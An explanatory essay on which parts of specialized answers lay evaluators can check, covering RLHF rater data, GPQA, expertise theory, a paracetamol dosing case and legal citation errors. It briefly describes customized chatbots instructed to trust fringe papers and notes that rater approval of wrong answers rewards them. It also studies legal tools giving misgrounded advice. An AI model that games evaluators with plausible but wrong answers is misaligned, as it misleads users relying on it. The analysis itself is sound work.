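# Checkable facts and expert reasoning: what non-experts can verify in specialized answers

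## Judging an expert answer without expert training

A specialized answer is one whose correctness depends on knowledge that people normally gain through training and practice. It might explain what a clause in a lease means, which drug suits a patient, or whether a proof holds. The people who have to judge such an answer often lack that knowledge, which is why they asked. A lay evaluator is a person who judges a specialized answer without training in its field, usually with a web search and a few simple tools. The term is relative to the subject, so a heart surgeon is a lay evaluator of tax advice.

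Chatbots built on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce new text, now answer questions in law, medicine, mathematics and software. Users judge these answers when they decide whether to rely on them. Paid raters also judge them, and companies use the ratings to train the models.

### Who rates the answers, and with what

Anthropic works with data-work platforms whose workers help improve its Claude models through "preference selection", according to a passage from its Claude Opus 4.8 system card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes such work in much more detail. A team at Nvidia collected over 40,000 comparisons between pairs of model responses from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics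 questions, and work experience in software engineering for code. The requirements were lower for general questions, which make up 46% of the set.

Annotators could check facts with a public search engine and sources outside paywalls, but they could not use language models. Three to five people independently judged each pair of responses on a scale from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, and each gave a reason of 10 to 50 words. Annotators' time on each pair included reading two responses of about 1,700 characters each and up to 2,000 words of earlier conversation, doing any searches, and writing the justifications.

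Wang and colleagues then kept the three closest ratings for each pair and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely. The remaining ratings had a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This high agreement is evidence that the raters applied the guidelines in the same way, but it is weaker evidence that they were right, because all three could confirm the same citation and miss the same faulty step.

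The Nvidia guidelines also required annotators to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. This keeps out of the dataset many of the ratings in which a lay mistake would do the most harm, but it also means the model gets no human feedback from this source on how to give such advice. Patients who ask for medical advice at home still have to judge the answers themselves.

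### How a rating becomes a training signal

The training method that uses these comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A developer has a model produce two responses to the same prompt, and an evaluator picks the better one. After many thousands of such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number *r*. In the usual formulation, the difference between two numbers stands for the probability that an evaluator prefers one response to the other:

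P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that an evaluator picks A. A one-point lead for A raises the chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the evaluators' choices. The developer then trains the original model to produce high-scoring responses, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

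This formula has no separate term for correctness, which affects the result only to the extent that evaluators notice it and prefer it. When an evaluator accepts a wrong answer, this false approval counts as an ordinary data point in the answer's favour. Experiments are needed to show how far such data points mislead a model in practice.

RLHF also tends to apply where answers are hardest to check. Wang and colleagues observe that developers can use rules to reward a model in mathematics, logical reasoning and competitive programming, because a program can verify the answers. Human feedback remains important for responses that are harder to verify, such as an engaging story. The reader's taste is a reasonable standard for a story, but not for professional advice, which is often just as hard to verify and can harm a reader who likes it.

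### Facts, warrant and conclusion

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into parts in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), and his terms help specify what an evaluator accepts in accepting an answer. An argument begins with facts, which he called data, and ends with a conclusion, which he called the claim. The inference step is the move from the facts to the conclusion, and the warrant is the rule or reason that justifies that move. Speakers usually leave the warrant out.

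In Toulmin's example, Harry was born in Bermuda (fact), so he is presumably a British subject (conclusion). The warrant is that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Toulmin added two parts that matter for judging expert answers. Backing is whatever supports the warrant, here the nationality statutes. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the warrant does not apply, such as both of Harry's parents being aliens.

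A birth certificate shows where a person was born, but nothing on it would prompt a reader to ask about the rest of nationality law. Someone who knows that law asks about the parents at once, because they know when the general rule about birthplace doesn't apply. Much of trained judgment is the ability to tell whether a consideration applies, how much weight it deserves and what is missing.

### A worked example: four sentences about paracetamol

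An adult who weighs 42 kg and has barely eaten for days asks a chatbot about taking paracetamol (acetaminophen). The chatbot replies, "The adult maximum is 4 g a day. Two 500 mg tablets four times a day make 4 g. This limit is on the label. So this is safe for you."

A reader can check the 4 g figure with a search. emc's *Paracetamol 500 mg Tablet*, the official product information on a British medicines website, rules out more than 4 g in 24 hours under any circumstances. Zentiva's *Paracetamol 500mg Tablets (P)*, another manufacturer's equivalent document, gives the same maximum as eight tablets and does not reduce it for lighter adults. The figure is less universal than the reply implies, since a label in the Geneesmiddeleninformatiebank, the Dutch medicines database, has a maximum of 3 g a day for people above 55 kg. Checking the arithmetic takes a calculator at most: 2 × 500 mg × 4 =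 4,000 mg, or 4 g. The sentence about the label is a citation, so a reader can check it by opening the label and finding the line.

All three of the evaluator's checks have come out well, but the conclusion "safe for you" also depends on an unstated assumption that a dose within the adult maximum is safe for every adult. That assumption is false. emc's *Paracetamol 1000 mg Tablets*, the British product information for a stronger tablet of the same drug, gives a lower limit for adults under 50 kg and for people with dehydration or chronic malnutrition: 60 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, up to 2 g. For this person, 60 × 42 = 2,520 mg, so the 2 g cap applies, and the dose in the reply is twice that.

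The single doses are also too large. The same document recommends 10 to 15 mg per kilogram at a time, which for 42 kg means 420 to 630 mg. Two 500 mg tablets come to almost 24 mg per kilogram.

Lack of food adds a separate danger. The liver turns a small share of each dose into a toxic by-product and normally neutralizes it with glutathione, which starvation depletes. Both British manufacturers of the 500 mg tablets therefore say that 5 g or more may damage the liver in patients with certain risk factors, including starvation, compared with 10 g or more in other adults. The 500 mg document on emc also reports cases of liver failure in patients who were severely malnourished or had a low body mass index. These warnings are on the same page that a reader would open to confirm the 4 g figure.

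A lay evaluator can confirm the 2 g limit by finding a source, and some patient readers would. But the reply gives readers no reason to look for it. It focuses on the adult maximum, and a search for the adult maximum in Britain returns 4 g. A pharmacist would ask about weight and meals before choosing a limit.

Some parts of the case also can't be settled by looking them up. Whether several days of hardly eating count as "starvation" or "chronic malnutrition", as the labels use those terms, is a clinical question. So is what the person's weight means for their health, since 42 kg is within the ordinary body mass index range for someone 1.50 m tall but severely underweight for someone 1.65 m tall, and the reply includes no question about height. The 2 g limit applies at either height because it depends on weighing under 50 kg. Deciding how far below that limit to go, and whether to take the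 drug at all, requires clinical training.

### What time and the web can add

A thorough search would show that the paracetamol reply is wrong, which raises the question of how much a capable non-expert gains from plenty of time online. The best-known measurement comes from GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a test that David Rein and colleagues designed so that a web search would not be enough to answer it. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, each with four possible answers.

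*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports the original results for GPQA. People who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly. Highly skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly, after more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. Guessing would give 25%. The experts' score rises to 74% after discounting errors identified in retrospect. *Sanity Checks* attributes these errors to questions the experts came to see as flawed, while the GPQA paper's abstract describes them as clear mistakes by the experts.

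A sample question reproduced in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* suggests why the web helped so little. Two quantum states last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the question is which of four energy gaps, from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁴ electronvolts (eV, a unit of energy), would let an observer tell them clearly apart. The necessary constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ eV·s, is easy to find, and dividing it by the shorter lifetime gives 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ eV. The hard part is knowing to do this division. A short-lived state has no sharp energy, the division gives the approximate spread, and two states are distinguishable only if the gap between them exceeds that spread. Only the 10⁻⁴ eV option does. As in the paracetamol case, a non-expert can look up the fact and do the arithmetic but would need to know the warrant already.

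GPQA's non-experts had to produce an answer, however, whereas a lay evaluator receives one with reasons attached. That may make the evaluator's task easier, since a supplied explanation contains terms to search for. Researchers who study debate between AI systems as an aid to human judges also hypothesize that finding a flaw in a wrong statement is often easier than confirming a right one. But receiving an answer with reasons may also make the task harder. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) suggests that unsure judges fall back on shortcuts such as confirmation bias and fluency bias, the tendency to believe what reads smoothly. The paper adds that verifying AI solutions is often difficult even for domain experts, and that most research on helping judges has tested only whether the final verdict was right. Far fewer studies have tested whether a judge who rejected a flawed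 solution had found the real flaw. The 34% therefore shows that half an hour of searching helped little when people had to work out the answer, but it doesn't directly estimate how often they would have accepted a wrong one.

GPQA is nearly obsolete as a test of models. Most developers report scores on its Diamond subset, 198 questions that expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the benchmark came out. In Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, an independent set of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now scores 96.3%. Vals AI, another independent evaluator, no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated. Artificial Analysis lists the expert and non-expert scores of 65% and 34% next to the Diamond scores, but this comparison somewhat favors the models because *Sanity Checks* gives those figures for GPQA as a whole,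 while Diamond includes only questions that its expert validators got right.

On questions like these, a lay evaluator usually faces a system that answers better than they could, so agreeing with it is mostly a good bet. A score of 96.3% still leaves about seven wrong answers in 198, and each of them can include a correct constant, correct arithmetic and a real reference. Someone can eventually score multiple-choice physics answers against a key, but the person who weighs 42 kg has only a reply whose figure, arithmetic and citation are all in order. That reply can pass every check the person is able to make and still be wrong.

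## What makes a claim checkable by lookup

The person in the paracetamol example could confirm a figure, a multiplication and a citation within minutes. That depended partly on the claims and partly on the person, who could read English, had a search engine and was willing to open a product label. An exact definition of a checkable claim has to include both. A claim is lookup-checkable for a particular person, with particular tools and a particular amount of time, when some procedure meets two conditions:

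1. The person can carry it out with those tools in that time.
2. The person can recognize the result as settling the claim, one way or the other, without trained judgment.

Whether a claim is checkable by lookup can depend on the person, the tools and the time. Someone who reads Dutch can quickly check the Dutch paracetamol label. Nvidia's annotators could not use sources behind paywalls, so they could not check a figure in the body of a subscription article, though a university student could find it in a minute.

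The first condition requires only that a procedure exists, even if no one thinks of it, so the 2 g paracetamol limit counts as lookup-checkable. The definition therefore describes the most a lay evaluator could catch, and real evaluators will usually catch less.

Some claims can be refuted by a check but not confirmed by one. The mathematician Leonhard Euler conjectured that a fifth power is never the sum of two, three or four fifth powers of positive whole numbers. Checking cases could never have confirmed this, because there are infinitely many. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, and anyone with a calculator can check that both sides equal 61,917,364,224. A single counterexample can also refute a claim that something doesn't exist, such as "no court has ever ruled otherwise", but a search that finds none is only weak evidence for the claim.

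### Retrieving, recomputing and executing

Looking up a claim means finding a source and comparing it with the claim. This works best when the source creates the fact, as a statute does with its own wording or a contract with its notice period. More often the source only reports the fact, so a reader who looks up the mass of the electron relies on the people who measured it. Lookup takes no trained judgment as long as the reader knows which sources have authority. Most people know that a drug's official label has more authority than a forum post, but in an unfamiliar field they may not know which sources to trust, and then finding a sentence that matches the claim is much weaker evidence that the claim is true.

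Recomputing means repeating a calculation from stated inputs. A match shows that the output follows from those inputs by that operation. The inputs may need to be looked up, and deciding whether the operation suits the problem often takes trained judgment, as with the division in the GPQA question.

Executing means running something, usually code, and watching what happens. If a chatbot claims that a function sorts lists, a person can give it a list and look at the result. This settles what the program did with that list on that machine. Successful runs can't prove that it sorts every list, though a single failure would disprove it, as a single counterexample disproved Euler's conjecture.

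A person may be able to run a procedure without being able to interpret its result. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) covers the decisions needed to reproduce a scientific paper that its text leaves out. Some become clear from the code of related papers, some from running the code, and some only from comparing many implementations across a research community. One of the paper's examples is judging from training logs whether an implementation is correct. A lay evaluator could produce the log by following instructions but would need a practitioner to interpret it.

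### Exoteric and esoteric statements

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, drew a similar distinction while asking how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He called a statement exoteric if a novice may be able to find out whether it is true, and esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice can't tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. Technical vocabulary is sometimes the obstacle, but few people can assess "this is safe for you" even though everyone understands it. Goldman added that novices are also badly placed to judge how strongly an expert's evidence supports the conclusion, which is the inference step in Toulmin's scheme.

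Goldman argued that the same statement can be esoteric or checkable by non-experts, depending on the position of the people judging it. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000 it was esoteric for ordinary people, who could only guess whether it was true. On the day itself, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check by looking at the sky.

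Goldman applied the same idea to repairs. The owner of a broken air conditioner can't tell beforehand whether a proposed treatment will work, but can feel the cold air afterwards. A novice who sees someone get such things right repeatedly has reason to trust that person, and Goldman discussed this track record as one of several kinds of indirect evidence. The idea is harder to apply to medicine. Goldman specified that the treated system should recover faster than untreated ones, but a patient who feels better after a week on a drug can't observe how they would have felt without it. Anyone can see the recovery, but showing that the drug caused it usually takes a trial.

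Lookup-checkable claims are a broader category than exoteric statements because they include claims that a novice can settle only by relying on someone else's record. Such a check is only as reliable as the record. Astronomers publish eclipse tables that run centuries ahead, so a reader with a search engine can already check the Santa Fe prediction by trusting the astronomers. A person standing in Santa Fe in 2130 will be able to check it without trusting anyone.

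### What reading leaves out

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have argued that a lay evaluator can't replace training with reading, however much they read. The lowest level on their scale of expertise is what they call beer-mat knowledge, which *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of their book, describes as the level needed for pub quizzes. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a reader's notes on the scale, gives the example that knowing how a bishop moves doesn't make someone a chess player.

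Primary source knowledge is higher up. Collins, Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo (2016), in *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge*, define it as what a non-expert can learn by diligently reading the scientific journals without taking part in the specialty's cultural life. It is roughly the most that a lay evaluator can gain from retrieval. Interactional expertise, which people acquire by talking with specialists over a long time, is the level above it, followed by the ability to contribute to the field.

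Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, argue that a person who has only talked with practitioners can make technical judgments as good as theirs. Collins tested this on himself after decades of studying gravitational wave physicists as a sociologist. He and specialists in the field answered technical questions without consulting sources. Collins (2018), in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?*, reports that he did better than the specialist in one test. In another, he came close to a panel of specialists and clearly beat physicists from other fields. This evidence is limited because it comes from two tests of one person, who also helped develop the theory. It does suggest that lay readers are held back more by a lack of contact with the people who write and argue about the papers than by a lack of laboratory experience.

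Contact with specialists teaches people what to read and what not to read, according to *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026). The South African dispute over AZT, a drug against HIV, shows what can happen without that knowledge. According to *Primary source knowledge and technical decision-making* (2007), President Thabo Mbeki read some scientific papers on the drug's toxicity and then decided to bar it from the public health sector, maintaining that its safety was a matter of scientific controversy. Anyone could have confirmed that some papers reported toxic effects, but a search could not show whether specialists still took the controversy seriously, or how they weighed those effects against the infections the drug prevented.

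According to a review in American Scientist, the scheme in Collins and Evans's book works when one specialty is clearly relevant but less well when several compete. Trained judgment has the same problem, since it is sometimes unclear whose training counts. Collins and Goldman also disagree about what an expert is. Goldman requires a substantial body of true beliefs and the skill to apply them to new questions. Collins defines an expert as someone socialized by a specialist group, who can still be wrong. On his view even astrology has experts, so a claim can need trained judgment without anyone's training being good enough to settle it.

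The philosopher Michael Polanyi, whom Collins credits with the term "tacit knowledge", raises a difficulty for the definition. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), he denied any sharp division between tacit and explicit knowledge, because people must understand and apply even explicit knowledge tacitly. Reading a drug label, for example, takes the unspoken understanding that "in 24 hours" means any 24 hours and not a calendar day. If every check involves judgment, the second condition can exclude only judgment that people acquire through special training. It has to allow what nearly everyone in a society picks up by living in it, which Collins calls ubiquitous expertise. The boundary shifts over time. Driving was a rare skill when cars were new, and now it is close to universal.

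Some tacit knowledge is tacit only because no one has written it down, and once a specialist does, others can look it up. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's judgment can't be written down this way. They used 317 million judgments on 2.8 million texts, including votes on answers and decisions to accept a change to a program. They predicted these judgments with programs alone, with programs plus written criteria that a language model applied, and with a model trained directly on the texts and judgments. Depending on the task, the written criteria left a gap of 8–26% in mathematics and 8–28% in software. They do not claim that the gap consists of tacit knowledge, and the judgments also record which work people favored, which isn't always the correct work. Still, the written criteria missed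 part of what people responded to, even in the two fields with the most formal checks.

### True, objective, simple and important claims

A false claim can still be checkable by lookup. For example, a search refutes "The British adult maximum for paracetamol is 6 g a day" in seconds. A non-expert may have no way to check a true claim, such as a doctor's correct remark that a lump is harmless.

Whether a forty-page proof contains a gap is an objective question, but few people can answer it. Opinions, by contrast, can leave records that people can check. *AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to detect factual claims in political speech, defines a statement as verifiable if it is specific enough to guide a search for evidence. By this standard, "MIT is a good university" is less verifiable than a statement about MIT's place in a named ranking, though the ranking may reflect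 opinions too. The criterion concerns only the statement, but whether a claim can be checked by lookup also depends on who is searching. Applying even this simpler criterion took judgment. Two doctoral students who knew the subject labeled sentences independently, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.69 for political speeches and 0.58 for tweets about COVID-19.

A claim's simplicity is a poor guide to how easily it can be checked. "This clause is enforceable" is four words long, but a lawyer may need a day to check it. The claim that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 looks difficult, but one line of code can now confirm it. Finding those factors was hard work for the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole, who presented them in 1903.

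A claim's importance is separate from whether it can be checked. Fact-checkers call a claim "check-worthy" if it is both possible to check and important enough to be worth checking. A reader can easily look up the page count of a cited article, but it hardly matters. Whether a patient should have an operation matters a great deal, but a reader can't settle that question by looking it up.

### Citations, consensus and ambiguous wording

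Suppose a chatbot writes that drug company money biases researchers, and cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues. The study, which Goldman discusses, compared published reports on new cancer drugs. It found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of those with company sponsors. A non-expert can confirm that the study exists and contains these figures.

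It is harder to tell whether the paper's findings support the chatbot's sentence. Companies might mainly sponsor studies of drugs that already look promising, which would make their reports less often unfavorable without any bias. Thinking of this alternative and judging how likely it is takes some training. If the chatbot had written only that company-sponsored reports were less often unfavorable, a reader could have checked the sentence by comparing it with the paper. So readers can check by lookup whether a source supports a sentence that restates what the source reports, but lookup is often not enough when the sentence goes further.

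A lay evaluator can look up expert consensus even on a question of pure reasoning. Readers can confirm in any encyclopedia that four colors are enough to color every flat map so that neighboring regions differ, though few could follow the proof. The theorem is lookup-checkable by the definition, but an answer's argument for it isn't, and that argument can be wrong even though the theorem is right. Similarly, a reader can confirm a legal or medical principle found in every textbook without being able to tell whether it applies to the case at hand.

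Consensus is also worth less than the number of people who share it may suggest. Goldman showed this with a comparison of probabilities. If X and Y are two experts who both accept a claim, their agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

[P(X accepts | true) / P(X accepts | false)] × [P(Y accepts | X accepts, true) / P(Y accepts | X accepts, false)]

Suppose expert X accepts true claims 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. X's acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4, which takes a listener from 50% to 80%. If expert Y is equally reliable and judges the claim independently, Y's acceptance multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if Y is just as likely to follow X when the claim is false as when it is true, Y's agreement adds no evidence and the listener stays at 80%. A lay evaluator can count the experts who agree but often can't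 tell how many of them reached the conclusion separately.

Two readers can also understand the same source correctly and still disagree about whether it supports a claim. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a news summary. According to the summary, Angela Merkel made her remarks about Europe's independence "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The summary fits the article if "Brexit" is a separate event that preceded her remarks, but not if the phrase means that Trump commented on Brexit.

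Deciding which reading is meant solves the problem here, since a lay evaluator can check each one. Other ambiguities, such as what counts as "chronic malnutrition" on the paracetamol label, take training to resolve. A claim that depends on a clinical category like this fails the second condition even when both readers have found the right page.

### An AI assistant that checks the derivation

A lay reader can now paste a derivation into an AI assistant and ask whether each step holds. This takes a minute, and the answer can be a plain yes or no. Because the definition of "checkable by lookup" depends on the reader's tools, more claims now seem to meet it.

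There is a good case for this view, because people already accept results from tools whose workings they can't follow. Few calculator users could explain how a calculator finds a square root. Users trust calculators because of their record, and AI systems are building a record too, including high scores on GPQA Diamond.

An assistant can also point to a specific error that the reader can check, rather than give only a verdict. Suppose a derivation replaces √(x²) with x, and the assistant reports that this fails for negative numbers. The reader can try x = −1, find that √(x²) is 1 rather than −1, and see that the step is wrong. The reader might never have found the flaw alone, but can confirm it with a calculator and no trained judgment.

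The opposing argument starts from the second condition. When the assistant replies that every step is valid, the reader again has a fluent specialized text they can't assess, because a mistaken reply would look the same. If the derivation came from the same model, or from a similar one trained on similar data, the assistant may share the blind spot that produced the error. By Goldman's formula, its approval then adds less than an independent expert's would, and possibly nothing.

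Collins and his co-authors doubt that chatbots have the relevant expertise, because chatbots have never taken part in a scientific community. They asked several chatbots to write a physics paper about a supposed detection by LIGO, the gravitational wave observatory, of a 1,000-solar-mass black hole merging with a 10-solar-mass neutron star. Only one or two of the chatbots noticed that neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that LIGO couldn't have detected a system with a black hole that heavy. Because the chatbots were asked to write a paper rather than check one, the test shows more about which errors they point out unprompted than about which they find when asked to look for them.

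Collins and colleagues also built customized versions of ChatGPT using GPT-5.1. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, an archive of alternative views in science, and told it to treat them as authoritative and not compare them with mainstream work. Two physicists then marked answers about the fine structure constant, a basic quantity in atomic physics. Ordinary ChatGPT received between 6 and 10 out of 10, while the customized version received mostly zeros. A new user would not have seen the instructions. The customized version failed because of what it was told to trust, and someone could give the same instructions to the stronger models OpenAI has since released.

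An assistant expands what a reader can verify when it gives them something to check, such as a counterexample, a quotation with its location or a lower dose limit for people under 50 kg. If it gives only an assurance, the reader is trusting another unverified expert, though perhaps a better one than they could otherwise consult.

Anyone can test a calculator on sums they already know, and it carries out the same operation for every input. But each derivation an assistant judges is a new problem, and a lay user who accepts a wrong verdict may never find out, because most derivations are not tested by a later event, as an eclipse prediction is. This suggests that the assistant's assurance would be enough only if specialists had established its record by checking its verdicts on derivations of the same kind.

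## Correct facts applied to the wrong place, group, unit or version

A scope condition limits where a true statement applies, such as to a particular jurisdiction, patient group, unit or software version. In the paracetamol example, the 4 g limit depended on body weight. Speakers often leave such conditions out because their usual listeners already meet them. For example, a pharmacist in Leeds has no reason to add "in Britain" when advising local customers.

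Some statements are true only under a certain condition. If an answer leaves out the condition and gives the statement to a reader who doesn't meet it, a search will still confirm the statement. The reader searches for the answer's own words and finds a genuine page on the right topic that says the same thing. The search doesn't show whether the reader meets the condition, because that depends on the reader's circumstances, which the page's writer didn't know.

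### A deadline for an appeal

Suppose someone loses a civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs in federal court, with judgment entered on May 1, 2026, and asks a chatbot whether they have 30 days to appeal. The chatbot says yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) use this example in *Position* to argue that researchers should judge legal answers by whether the cited law supports the claim in the user's situation.

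The citation is real. *Rule 4. Appeal as of Right* (2026), as published by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sets a 30-day period at 4(a)(1)(A). But 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days if a party is the United States, a federal agency or a federal officer sued in an official capacity. The Department of Veterans Affairs is a federal agency, so the person has 60 days. Counting from May 1, the 30-day period would end on Sunday, May 31, which the rules for counting time extend to Monday, June 1. The 60-day period ends on June 30. Someone who read the chatbot's reply in mid-June would conclude that it was too late to appeal, with two weeks still left.

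The opposite mistake can be more serious, because someone who lost to a private company and relied on the 60-day period could miss the real deadline. The Appellate Rules Advisory Committee's *Report to Standing Committee* notes that the periods are jurisdictional, which means an appeals court has no power to hear a late appeal. The district court can extend the time, but only if the party asks within 30 days after the deadline and shows excusable neglect or good cause.

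The 30-day sentence begins with an exception for Rules 4(a)(1)(B), 4(a)(4) and 4(c), so anyone who reads the whole sentence will see that other periods exist, though a search result or summary may leave the exception out. Checking whether an exception applies takes some work. Rule 4(a)(4) restarts the time to appeal when a party files certain motions after the judgment, and Rule 4(c) covers people in prison.

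### Claim, authority and context

Taranukhin and Shwartz build on Toulmin's idea of a warrant but apply the word to a relation W(c, a, k) between a claim c, an authority a and a legal context k. The context includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date, the type of user and the procedural posture, which is the stage and form that a case has reached. An authority warrants a claim if all of these hold:

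- the source exists;
- it supports the claim;
- it applies in the context;
- it is current on the date in question;
- it has the legal status that the answer gives it.

A reader can check whether a source exists without knowing anything about the case. Whether the source applies, is current and is binding depends on the details of the case, so the same sentence with the same citation can be justified for one user but not for another.

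Taranukhin and Shwartz apply the test only to consequential claims, those whose truth could change what a user does, such as claims about a deadline or a right. They list eight ways an answer can fail. The first two columns below follow their list, and the last gives what a lay reader would typically find by opening the cited source.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | What the reader finds |
|---|---|---|
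| Existence | The case, statute or quotation does not exist | Nothing, so the check catches the error |
| Attribution | A real source does not support the claim | A genuine document on the right topic |
| Authority status | The answer treats a dissent, a trial ruling or a commentary as controlling law | The claimed words, often with no sign of their legal force |
| Jurisdiction | The rule belongs to another court or legal system | A rule that is true somewhere else |
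| Temporality | The rule is obsolete, overruled or not yet in force | The claimed rule, often with no mention of its later fate |
| Procedural posture | The answer ignores the stage of the case, the burden of proof or the remedy | A correct general statement |
| False-premise compliance | The answer builds on the user's mistaken assumption | Sometimes no source, sometimes one on the right topic |
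| Epistemic overreach | The answer is confident although authority conflicts or facts are missing | Perhaps a source that supports one side |

Taranukhin and Shwartz tried out their labels in a small pilot. They wrote six prompts and hand-wrote three short answers to each. One stated the default rule, one refused or gave a general disclaimer, and one gave a narrow answer with its conditions. They then extracted and labeled 42 pairs of claim and authority from the 18 answers.

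Two prompts were about appeals, one against the Department of Veterans Affairs and the other against a private company. Another asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, even though she joined the majority. A fourth asked whether the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* still controls abortion cases, although the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022. A fifth asked whether a missed bankruptcy deadline bars an appeal. The last asked how long a tenant without heating has to file a claim, but didn't mention where the tenant lives.

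All 18 answers cited real, on-topic sources, but five of the six default answers failed on warrant. The one that passed, about the private company, is almost word for word the answer that failed for Veterans Affairs. Both cite the same rule and give the same advice, and only the losing party's opponent differs. A reader who checks the answers against their source, without thinking about the case, can't tell which one is sound.

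The six refusals made no unsupported legal claims, but they failed on the label for a suitable response because each left out information that the law supported. The narrow answers passed on every label. The one for Veterans Affairs included both periods, an explanation that the period depends on whether a federal agency is a party, and an instruction to verify who the parties were.

These results do not show how often real systems make such mistakes, because Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote the answers to display the failures. They present the pilot as a test of whether the labels can distinguish warrant from simpler measures. Some of the contrast is also generous to their case, because the default answers about Ginsburg and the heating pass the existence check only by naming no source. The matched pair of appeals is stronger evidence because it isolates a single fact about the user. As a next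 step, they propose testing several public systems on 20 to 50 prompts, and they concede that their argument would weaken if the new labels rarely changed the verdict.

### Errors in commercial legal research tools

Evidence about real products is older. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three legal research tools in which a language model writes answers from retrieved legal documents. They publicly registered their 202 questions before the test so that they could not pick ones the tools were known to fail. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on jurisdiction or date, 22 contained a false premise and 30 asked for simple facts. People with legal expertise graded each answer by hand.

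The team counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that it was correct but cited a source that it misinterpreted or that did not apply. Their example is the true statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. If a correct answer cited no authority for its key claims, the team counted it as incomplete.

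LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, gave incomplete answers to 18% and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on about 42%, incomplete on 25% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, from Westlaw's parent company Thomson Reuters, was accurate on about 20%, incomplete on 62% and hallucinated on about 17%. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database.

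Magesh and colleagues also sorted the hallucinations by contributing cause. One cause, "inapplicable authority," is citing a source from the wrong jurisdiction, statute or court, or one that a later decision has overruled. It contributed to 38% of hallucinations from Lexis+ AI, 34% from Ask Practical Law AI and 23% from Westlaw. Multiplying these shares by each tool's hallucination rate puts the problem in roughly 6% to 8% of each tool's answers.

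Lexis+ AI, for example, reported that a Missouri law made unauthorized camping on state land a misdemeanor, and cited *Byrd v. State*. In that case, the Missouri Supreme Court discussed the law but struck it down. A lay reader who searched the case for "camping" would find a match.

In April 2024, Ask Practical Law AI answered that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes Texas. This was wrong at the time. The article it cited reported that the Fifth Circuit had found the federal ban on possession unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit that June, which made the same answer correct.

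In a trial question outside the scored set, Lexis+ AI applied the undue burden test and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. The answer relied on the part of *Reynolds* that describes *Casey*, which has been overruled. No court had overturned *Reynolds* itself, so a reader who checked whether it was still good law would have seen a positive symbol beside it in the LexisNexis service that tracks this.

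Magesh and colleagues call such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. To find one, a person has to open the source, understand it, judge its authority and compare it with the claim. The rates are a poor guide to current products because the tools have changed since the tests, which took place between March and May 2024. The questions were also deliberately hard, and the team does not present the rates as estimates for everyday use.

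It is less clear how often such errors reach judges. Taranukhin and Shwartz cite 2026 news reports of court documents with inaccurate citations and invented or misattributed authority, but they do not count how often lawyers cited a real case for something it did not hold.

### Normal for whom

A laboratory's normal range, or reference range, describes a particular group of people. Laboratories usually test healthy people and take the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. If healthy people's results differ by sex or age, a single range will fit some of them badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the upper limit for a liver enzyme is 45 units for men and 35 for women. A woman with a result of 40 who looks up the normal range and finds only the men's limit will mistake a raised result for a normal one.

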